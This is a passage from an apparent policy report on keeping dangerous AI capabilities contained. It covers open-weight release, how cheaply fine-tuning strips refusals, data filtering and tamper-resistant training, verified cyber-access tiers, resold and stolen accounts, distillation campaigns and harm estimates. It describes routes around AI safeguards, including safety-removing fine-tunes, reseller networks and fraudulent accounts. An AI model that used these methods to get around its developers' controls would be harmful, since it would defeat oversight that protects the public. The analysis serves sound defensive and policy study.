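A careful company can use the same powers to make its agent safer, by logging every command and blocking more actions than a provider would. But these safeguards exist only if the operator chooses to add them.

Trained refusals remain in the weights after release, but an operator can remove them cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. People also merge published models, compress them or build agents around them, then upload the results for others to alter again. The developer's safety tests covered only the original, and nobody has to test a derivative before using it.

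### Ordinary users and determined ones

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a set of guidelines for companies that publish powerful models, written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. It sorts the people who might misuse such a model into four groups. Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on ready-made software and published jailbreaks. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to the developer's own.

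A safeguard that takes expertise to remove holds back ordinary users only until a professional team strips it out and uploads the altered model. After that, ordinary users just have to find the file. According to *Open Technical Problems*, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

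### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Fine-tuning can quickly remove a model's refusal to share knowledge because the knowledge is still in the weights. A developer can try to keep the model from learning it in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach for knowledge related to biological weapons.

Their filter worked in two stages. A language model compiled a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on risky biology. Any training document with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier, which judged whether the content was a real concern or, say, an ordinary biology lesson. More than 91% of documents never reached the classifier, so the whole procedure took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version dropped the classifier and deleted every document the word list caught,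 about 8% of the main training data.

The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered or unfiltered text. The filtered models did poorly on a multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore that knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after training had withstood.

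This is the best published result for a safeguard that has to keep working once the weights are public, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion the models were originally trained on. *Open Technical Problems* points out that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable text may be harder than paying for the computing, but nobody has established how much it would slow an attacker down.

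Tools weaken the defence further. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, and that none of the defences they tested withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. An agent with a search tool could look up what its training had left out, and the operator decides whether it has one. A model without a background in biology might make worse use of what it found, as a human novice does, but *Open Technical Problems* identified no direct test of this in large models.

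Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. It seems to work when a developer can remove most of a scientific field, but not for general tendencies such as insulting people. One attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering is especially awkward for hacking because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, a US developer that published its first models in 2026, suggests that subjects differ because much dangerous biology rests on specific laboratory findings that a model learns from particular documents and could not easily work out for itself. The company calls this an open research question, since a model that reasons well enough might reconstruct what the filter removed.

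Filtering a model creates a real obstacle for an ordinary user who has no search tool, but it only delays a well-resourced team. It currently offers little protection against either of them using the model as an agent to attack computer networks.

### Training that is meant to resist retraining

Tamper-resistant training aims to adjust a finished model so that removing its safeguards would take an effort closer to training it from scratch. Some methods simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during development and change the weights until the fine-tuning no longer removes the safeguards.

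Researchers who propose such methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers have attacked these models, the best have held for only several hundred fine-tuning steps, according to *Open Technical Problems*. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that simple attacks defeated published defences. Methods that last longer tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

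An attacker with the weights can try as many approaches as he likes in private, and the developer can't repair his copy. The host of a closed model can retrain its filter after each new attack, whereas a defence in published weights has to withstand every method that anyone invents later. *Open Technical Problems* concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic goal is to make undoing it laborious. Published methods don't yet achieve even that against someone willing to retrain a model. Ordinary users never retrain one, so the normal refusals would have applied to them without these methods.

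### Testing the worst version before release

A developer can't stop others from altering a published model, but before release it can make such alterations itself and measure how dangerous the model becomes. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and gave it a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it as an agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

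The altered model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was also below "High", the level at which OpenAI's rules call for stronger safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models, it might slightly increase what people could do in biology. OpenAI reported that its internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after training with the company's advanced methods. METR (2025), an outside reviewer, assessed the testing method but not the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

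The open model scored nearly as well as the closed one on some tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models on that test scored within five points of the estimated level of human experts. The comparison with o3 is therefore reassuring only if OpenAI was right to place o3 below High.

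Thinking Machines ran a similar study on its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It fine-tuned them to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on dangerous subjects including biology, chemistry and hacking. The altered models remained comparable to open-weight models that people could already download, and four outside organisations that tested Inkling raised no greater concern. But this study only removed the models' refusals, whereas OpenAI's also tried to teach its model new dangerous skills. A professional team would attempt both, so OpenAI's study is the better estimate of the worst case.

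Even that estimate dates from the day of release. Better fine-tuning methods and longer reasoning can raise a model's abilities well above those its developer measured, and someone may later build a much better scaffold for it. The test doesn't restrict any user once the weights are public, so it helps only if a bad result would lead the developer to keep them private. Developers often skip the test. *Open Technical Problems* surveyed the leading open-weight models and found only one, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test.

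### How much risk does one more model add?

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both compared their models with what was already available. They were estimating marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as how much a release adds to the risk society already faces from existing models and other technologies. If a criminal can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one hardly hinders the criminal and prevents honest users from using it.

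The test is sensible for a single decision but unreliable over a long series, because small increases compound. Suppose each developer may publish a model that is up to 3% better at some dangerous task than the best one already public. After 20 releases, the newest model could be about 81% better than the best one public at the start (1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.81), even if every developer followed the rule.

The baseline also depends on the least careful company. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that one developer can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. After that, every later model of similar ability passes the marginal-risk test. Thinking Machines calls passing this test important but not sufficient, and also asked whether Inkling would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically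 check the cumulative trend in risk as well as the latest change.

### Opening access in stages

A developer can delay publishing the weights to learn more about the model first. Z.AI did so with GLM-5.3 in 2026, citing the risk of misuse. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

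Thinking Machines describes a similar sequence, with hosted fine-tuning as a stage between API access and release of the weights. Until the weights are released, the company keeps the controls that come with hosting the model. Defenders also get time to use the model to find and fix software flaws before attackers have the model.

The delay has to be short to keep pace with other releases. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that in July the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. If one developer spends a year on its release stages, attackers may use another company's model instead.

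Some researchers want methods that let people run a model without fully possessing it. The developer could keep a few of the model's layers on its own server, so that every answer requires a connection to it. Attackers can easily reconstruct the missing layers of small models, and nobody knows how much harder this becomes as models get larger. The developer could also make the model run only on approved hardware, or encrypt it so that it accepts only inputs the developer has encrypted. Existing encryption of this kind can handle models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than the leading models have.

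Gated downloads are much simpler. The developer puts the file behind a form and approves each applicant. This slows casual users and gives the developer a list of names, but it fails as soon as one recipient shares the file, so a determined person can wait for a leak like Stable Diffusion's.

### Licences

Some developers don't try to restrict use. Thinking Machines released its Inkling model under Apache 2.0, a common software licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model for almost any purpose (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*).

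Meta's licences for its Llama models are stricter and explicitly forbid military use, but Özcan and colleagues report that Chinese military users allegedly worked with the models. Meta had no account to close, and suing a foreign military would have been futile.

A licence influences a bank or a hospital, which has lawyers and a reputation and can lose a court case. But Tse and colleagues report that people who re-upload altered models don't reliably preserve the original restrictions, so an honest company may never see them. Under EU rules, whatever the licence says, anyone who significantly changes a general-purpose model's abilities or risks can become its "provider" and take on a provider's legal obligations. These obligations also matter mainly to firms that regulators can find.

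### Download sites and the tracing of copies

Most people get open-weight models from a few large websites, so these sites can impose some controls that the developer no longer can. They can ask users to identify themselves, attach warnings and remove models that break their rules. If a site deletes a version with no safeguards, fewer people will come across it. But copies already downloaded keep working, and the version's maker can upload it elsewhere under another name.

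The sites also have too many models to examine. In July 2025, Hugging Face offered more than 200,000 models just for generating text. *Open Technical Problems* reports that such platforms struggle to identify models that violate their policies, and a thorough check would mean fine-tuning each model to see what it could be made to do.

Tracing methods could help a site recognise a banned model under a new name, or help investigators with a suspect's computer establish which model the suspect had used. With access to two sets of weights, researchers can test statistically whether one model was derived from the other. A developer can also put a watermark into the weights, either as a faint numerical pattern or as an unusual response to a particular prompt. Neither method reveals who is running a copy in private, and a skilled attacker can defeat both with some effort.

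### The cost of hardware

The largest open-weight models need expensive machines. As a rough guide,

memory in gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight / 8

Inkling has 975 billion weights. Even compressed to 4 bits each, which usually reduces quality somewhat, they take up about 488 gigabytes. Storing them requires seven graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each, before counting the memory for the conversation. Inkling uses only 41 billion of its weights for any one token, which makes it faster, but the rest must still be available for other tokens. A model with 7 billion weights needs only 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits and runs on a laptop.

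Hardware requirements keep most individuals from running the strongest models at home and limit how many agents a small group can run at once. They don't stop a well-funded group, and others can rent the machines by the hour. The rental firm knows who is paying, but it usually doesn't inspect what its customers run. Hardware also becomes less of an obstacle as small models improve.

### Hosting firms

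Many people who use open-weight models never download one. They send their requests to a company that runs the model for them, and that company has most of the controls the developer gave up by releasing the weights, such as keeping logs and closing accounts. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act on misuse.

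Companies that host open-weight models can act only against their own customers. If one host bans a user, he can get the same model from another host or run it himself, with hardly any changes to his scaffold. A user banned by the developer of a closed model loses that model unless he can get back in. Hosts also compete with one another, so a strict one may lose honest customers who dislike false alarms. Their rules are therefore quite effective against ordinary users and careless agents, but they stop a determined attacker only if nearly all hosts apply them and he can't afford his own machines.

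Governments have noticed that hosts are easier to reach than users. Lawfare reported in 2026 on discussions in the United States about making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks from published models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. A rule for American hosts would mostly change which models American businesses use, and wouldn't stop someone who already has the weights from running them.

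### The case for publishing anyway

Many operators use open weights to take control away from the developer. A hospital can run an agent on patient records without sending them to another company. It can also keep the same version of the model for years, even if the developer stops offering it.

In July 2026, a group of technology companies made the broader case for open weights in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to US policymakers. They argued that open weights let small firms and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and that competition lowers prices and prevents a few providers from controlling the technology. They also defended distillation as an ordinary technique. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including OpenAI, which signed later. Tse and colleagues add that local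 groups can adapt open models to languages that large companies neglect, and that some safety research requires access to the weights.

The letter admits that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that altered versions are hard to trace. It argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably strong models. This argument is persuasive for a security team that can repair its own software quickly, but weaker for the many systems whose owners take months to install a repair, since an attacker with the same model needs only one system that is still vulnerable. Thinking Machines, which publishes its own weights, considers the net effect on security uncertain.

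The two camps disagree about publishing the strongest models, but they are closer than their slogans make them sound. Few people object to publishing a small model that helps students with algebra. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

### Withhold the strongest models, or decide case by case?

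Two proposals from autumn 2026 give different answers.

| | *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* | Tse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Regulators or a standards body | Mainly the developer |
| Weak models | Open weights | Open weights |
| Models in between | Open or gated, with more checks on users as ability rises | Staged or restricted release |
| Strongest models | No public weights | No release if the model crosses a "red line", such as a severe biological threat |
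| Main evidence | Ability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record | What attackers could make of the model, who they are, where people will use it and how well society could cope |

MAIAM places a system in the highest tier indicated by any of its four kinds of evidence. On its separate autonomy scale, a system at level 0 only answers prompts, one at level 3 works for long periods with authority to act, and one at level 4 can acquire resources or start further agents. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards the top tier even if its other abilities are modest.

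This scheme gives autonomy more importance than any other scheme for open weights discussed here, but its scale is hard to apply to a published model because the same weights can be at level 0 in a chat window and level 3 in a scaffold that someone else writes a month later. A regulator would have to rate the most autonomous agent that anyone could build from the weights, which might put many models in the top tier.

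Tse and colleagues avoid that problem by leaving loss of control off their list of risks that publication makes worse. They found no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk compared with hosting, and they would add it if such evidence appeared. The omission is questionable because they explain in the same framework that publication takes away the developer's ability to monitor and withdraw a model, which a provider would use to stop an agent that had escaped its operator's control.

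MAIAM needs regulators to apply it in every country with a strong developer. Most capable open-weight models are now Chinese, and a single government could leave the top tier open to everyone by declining to take part. The framework requires less from governments, but it is voluntary, and Z.AI helped write the rules it would use to judge its own releases.

They also differ on when a developer may publish a model it has held back. MAIAM's top tier covers systems "at or near the frontier". If the frontier moves as the best closed models improve, a developer could publish next year what it had to withhold this year, although the model would be just as dangerous. Tse and colleagues base the decision on how well society can cope, so a developer could release a model that is good at hacking once enough software owners had fixed the flaws it can find. Society's ability to cope is a better reason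 to publish than the model's age, but the framework provides no scale for measuring that ability and relies on "holistic judgment".

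## Do limits on hosted models hold against false identities, resold accounts and copying?

A developer that keeps its weights private can offer one model on different terms to different customers. In a verified-user programme, for example, a hospital's security team gets answers that an anonymous subscriber using the same interface doesn't. These limits depend on who the developer thinks is asking, so anyone who wants the restricted answers has a reason to use a false identity, buy somebody else's access or copy the model.

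### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely that year. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws first. Anthropic named the launch partners, which included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and also gave access to over 40 other organisations.

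Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need such tools. A company that can choose 200 partners by hand needs a standard procedure to admit hundreds of thousands, and each approved account adds another that somebody could steal or misuse.

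### Who qualifies, and what they get

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the procedure Anthropic introduced in October, which has three levels of access. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access. Red Team Access and Specialized Access are for organisations. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new applicant for Specialized Access, but Glasswing's members move to it automatically.

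Applicants prove who they are, describe their security work and attest that they have the required security controls. Anthropic may turn them down if it can't confirm what they do, if a government could force them to hand over access, or if they mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An approved organisation may use the model on its own code and systems. It needs separate approval to do security work for clients, who may receive finished reports and repaired code but may not prompt the model.

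Any customer can already ask Claude to find vulnerabilities in their own source code. Verification unlocks work that the classifiers often interrupt, such as analysing malware or proving that a flaw is exploitable. Some uses stay blocked even for verified customers, including ransomware development and mass data theft, according to Cycode, a security company in the programme.

By default, members must let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. However, until Anthropic's customer-controlled storage is ready, organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can join without letting Anthropic keep their data. Anthropic therefore can't search the past requests of some of the customers with the fewest restrictions.

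OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, also had three levels when the company described it in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). OpenAI showed how the answers differ with two requests about a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites:

| Access | Write code that exploits the flaw | Run the exploit against a live website |
|---|---|---|
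| GPT-5.5, ordinary account | Refuses and offers defensive help | Not shown |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Writes the exploit and a vulnerable practice server | Refuses and offers a safe check |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Not shown | Builds the attack and tries it on the practice server |

The middle level mostly relaxes the classifiers. But OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive, so part of the difference is in its weights. OpenAI didn't intend it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Anthropic doesn't change the weights. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did.

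OpenAI's safeguards are also supposed to stop verified users from attacking other people's systems, but a web address doesn't show whether its owner has agreed to a test. OpenAI writes that wider access will require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission, and an identity check addresses only the first.

In August, Anthropic began offering a narrower form of access that gives customers the model's results without letting them prompt it, so they can't tell it to write an exploit. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that runs Mythos 5 on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. This is a much firmer limit than a filter on free conversation, though the list would still help an attacker who submitted a copy of somebody else's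 code.

These programmes also give Anthropic and OpenAI influence over who can defend themselves well. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also need access to the right models.

### Resold and stolen access

A reseller opens accounts with a model's developer and passes other people's requests through them. The developer sees the reseller's account, payment card and internet address, and may never learn who wrote the request. The developer's filters still check the text and the model can still refuse, so a buyer gets no more than the account allows. A resold ordinary account mainly lets the buyer get around bans and regional restrictions. A verified account would also come with relaxed filters.

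In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) linked this trade to real attacks. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) is about "agentic offensive frameworks", scaffolds that let a model attack computer networks, which security testers originally built for authorised work. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that attackers combine these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The rise in AI-driven attacks began in September. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

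The agency lists open models and resellers together without saying how many attacks used each. If most used open models, better account checks would have prevented few of them. The agency found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good security would have stopped nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, advantages an agent gains from cheap access to a model over thousands of steps.

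Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once across Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms. The network mixed suspicious requests with those of unrelated customers and replaced each account that Anthropic closed. If providers closed 5% of the accounts every day, the network would need about 1,000 new ones a day to stay the same size. That is feasible if signing up requires only an email address, but very hard if each account needs a verified company behind it.

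Thieves can also take over honest customers' accounts. In March, for example, attackers stole one of METR's API keys. An API key is a string of characters that works for anyone who has a copy, so Anthropic is phasing out such keys for Defense Access. Members must stop using them by 15 December 2026, and until then each key expires after seven days. The recommended replacement lets the customer's server prove its identity and receive a temporary credential. Members must also adopt a login method that a fake website can't capture. These measures work against thieves but not against an approved customer who secretly sells access, because that customer's own server can pass on the buyer's requests.

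### False identities

Anthropic found that fraudsters most often exploited its sign-up routes for students, start-ups and security researchers, so it tightened its checks on all three. Generous terms attract fraud, and security researchers overlap with the people a cyber programme is meant to serve.

A front company is harder to catch than a forged document because it may be properly registered and employ real security staff. An identity check would then correctly identify the applicant without revealing who it works for. An honest firm can also be sold after approval, or an employee may use its access for a private job. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time, but this helps only if someone notices the sale or the misuse.

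Identity checks should therefore work best against people with little money or patience. A teenager who wants to try ransomware is unlikely to set up a security firm first, whereas an intelligence service could easily do so. Monitoring matters more against an applicant like the intelligence service, but an approved tester's requests are as ambiguous as an evaluator's. The most revealing evidence may come from outside the conversation, such as a target's complaint that nobody authorised the test.

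### Distillation: from hosted access to somebody else's weights

With resold or false accounts, the provider still runs the model and can stop it. Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a hosted model's saved answers, can produce a new model that the provider has no control over. The company can use the same supervised method that a fine-tuning service uses. Tool calls are text too, so the new model can also learn when to search, which command to try and how to recover from an error.

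On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers for reinforcement learning |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, computer use and vision |
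| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |

DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produced step-by-step training examples. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to that model.

A cap on each account would have done little here, because the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, although Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts and must have sent thousands of requests through many of them. Money is not much of an obstacle either. If MiniMax's answers averaged 1,000 tokens, they would total 13 billion tokens. At $40 per million, the November price of output from Mythos 5.2, they would cost $520,000, plus the cost of the prompts.

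Many of the prompts looked harmless one at a time, such as Anthropic's example of a request for expert data analysis with complete reasoning. The company recognised the campaigns by finding tens of thousands of variations on such prompts across coordinated accounts. It attributed them through internet addresses, payment methods and request records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The evidence is specific, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic published only a summary.

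Anthropic has since built classifiers to detect these patterns, and it shares technical clues with other AI companies and cloud providers. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers. That sounds difficult, because a clear explanation helps a model trained on it for much the same reasons that it helps a person.

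### Accusations and replies

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusation. Fortune (2026) covered the argument over what counts as theft and what is standard industry practice.

The dispute grew during the year. In July, Beijing made a counter-accusation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). On 8 September, US agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese firms of extracting abilities from American models. The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless and said distillation was a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry also threatened countermeasures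 if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation later that month.

The ministry is right about the technique. Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate and common, and the July open letter on open weights, which OpenAI signed, defended it. But Anthropic objects to the use of false accounts and the breach of its terms and regional restrictions, which the ministry's general defence of distillation doesn't address.

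It is much less clear how much the accused companies gained. Anthropic says their progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but a count of exchanges can't establish that. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that even Anthropic's later figures, which cover seven laboratories, don't measure how important distillation is to Chinese AI as a whole. Anthropic also has a stake in the answer, because it supports export controls and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them.

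Anthropic warns that distilled models probably lack its safeguards. They certainly lack its filters and account rules. A distilled model would learn to refuse only if its makers kept Claude's refusals in the training data or added their own. Withholding the riskiest answers from ordinary accounts keeps those answers out of a distiller's data. But the distillation campaigns targeted coding and tool use, which Anthropic sells to everyone and which an attacking agent also needs.

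### Stolen weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the model itself rather than an imitation, and can use it as freely as anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, somebody who stole Fable's weights would have the version that Anthropic reserves for vetted users, and verification can't prevent this.

### Whom does a restriction delay?

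If determined attackers can steal, distil or buy access, a restriction may mostly hold up honest defenders. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats each route to an adequate substitute as having a constant chance of success at any moment, called its rate. For independent routes the rates add up:

λ = λ(theft) + λ(distillation) + λ(bought access) + λ(other models) + …

The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of having a substitute by year t is 1 − e^(−λt). In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After a year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute, so the restriction would favor the attackers. If better checks on accounts cut the attackers' rate to 0.5, 39% of them would have a substitute after a year, and the defenders would have the advantage. The rates are assumptions, but the calculation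 shows why leaks matter to defenders who obey the rules.

Commey doesn't conclude that developers should publish such models. Casual attackers, who can't steal or distil a model, would gain almost the full benefit of a public release, and nobody could recall the weights.

Project Glasswing resembles another policy in the model, a head start for selected defenders. It works only if they finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate μ and the release comes after τ years, the chance of success is

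μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If attackers have the baseline rate of 0.95 and the release comes after six months, defenders who need six months on average (μ = 2) succeed 52% of the time, while those who need three months (μ = 4) succeed 74% of the time. Repair speed is a constraint for Glasswing. Anthropic found in June that checking and fixing flaws had become harder than finding them.

### Putting numbers on the tiers

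Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate how much cybercrime the same model would add under different forms of release. They start with ten kinds of attack and calculate, for each,

added harm = extra attempts × chance of success × damage per success

The estimated damage from phishing is $19.2 billion a year, assuming 16 million extra attempts, a 12% success rate and $10,000 of damage per successful attempt. For a model as capable as Mythos Preview on a public API, the estimated damage across all ten categories, including phishing, is $67.9 billion a year.

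They then multiply each kind of harm by an exposure factor, which compares a form of release with the public API. The table gives their central estimates.

| Form of release | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted API for verified users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
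| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The factor has five parts:

exposure = A × C × T × D + L

A is the attackers' access, C the share of the model's ability that they keep, T how much they can use it, D the chance that monitoring misses them, and L the leakage that bypasses these controls. As an invented example, suppose a tenth of attackers get in, keep 90% of the ability, can use the model half as much as they want and escape detection 20% of the time. Without leakage, the exposure is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.009.

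For a trusted API, the factor rises from 0.001 for unskilled criminals to 0.09 for state-backed attackers. Anterola and colleagues assume that identity checks exclude about 99% of unskilled criminals but almost no state-backed attackers, because a state can pose as a legitimate customer.

The low figure for a trusted API depends heavily on leakage (L). L is added after the other factors are multiplied, so even a very good identity check can't reduce it. The next table adds the same amount of leakage to every kind of attack.

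| Extra leakage | Added harm with a trusted API |
|---|---|
| None | $0.32 billion |
| 0.01 | $1.0 billion |
| 0.10 | $7.1 billion |
| 0.57 | $39 billion, about the same as the filtered API |
| 1.00 | $68 billion, about the same as the public API |

A trusted API therefore keeps its place in the ranking unless more than half of public exposure leaks through. But if only 1% leaks through, the harm triples to $1 billion, the yearly amount that Anterola and colleagues use as a reference point. A 0.5% yearly chance that somebody steals and publishes the weights would raise the expected harm from any hosted form by up to $0.7 billion, which hardly changes the total for a public API but triples it for a trusted one. Distillation would narrow the gap between a public API and open weights, since some of the harm from public access would then come from copies that nobody can withdraw.

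Anterola and colleagues call their values "author-calibrated priors", meaning their own starting assumptions, and warn against using them in release decisions without independent validation. They cite no source for the exposure factors. The starting figure of $500 billion for yearly cybercrime is uncertain, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the model leaves out any help that AI gives defenders.

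The $67.9 billion total is also a poor measure of the rare skills that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, because about 73% of it comes from phishing and other common crimes. On the same assumptions, a model that never completed the simulated network attack used to measure hacking ability would still add $49.9 billion.

Anterola and colleagues make a strong claim only about the public API, whose modelled harm exceeds $1 billion across the full range of starting figures. For a trusted API, they want auditors to measure how often identity checks accept impostors, how often attackers take over accounts or get past monitoring, and how well the developer protects its weights. They caution that some of this data may not be public.
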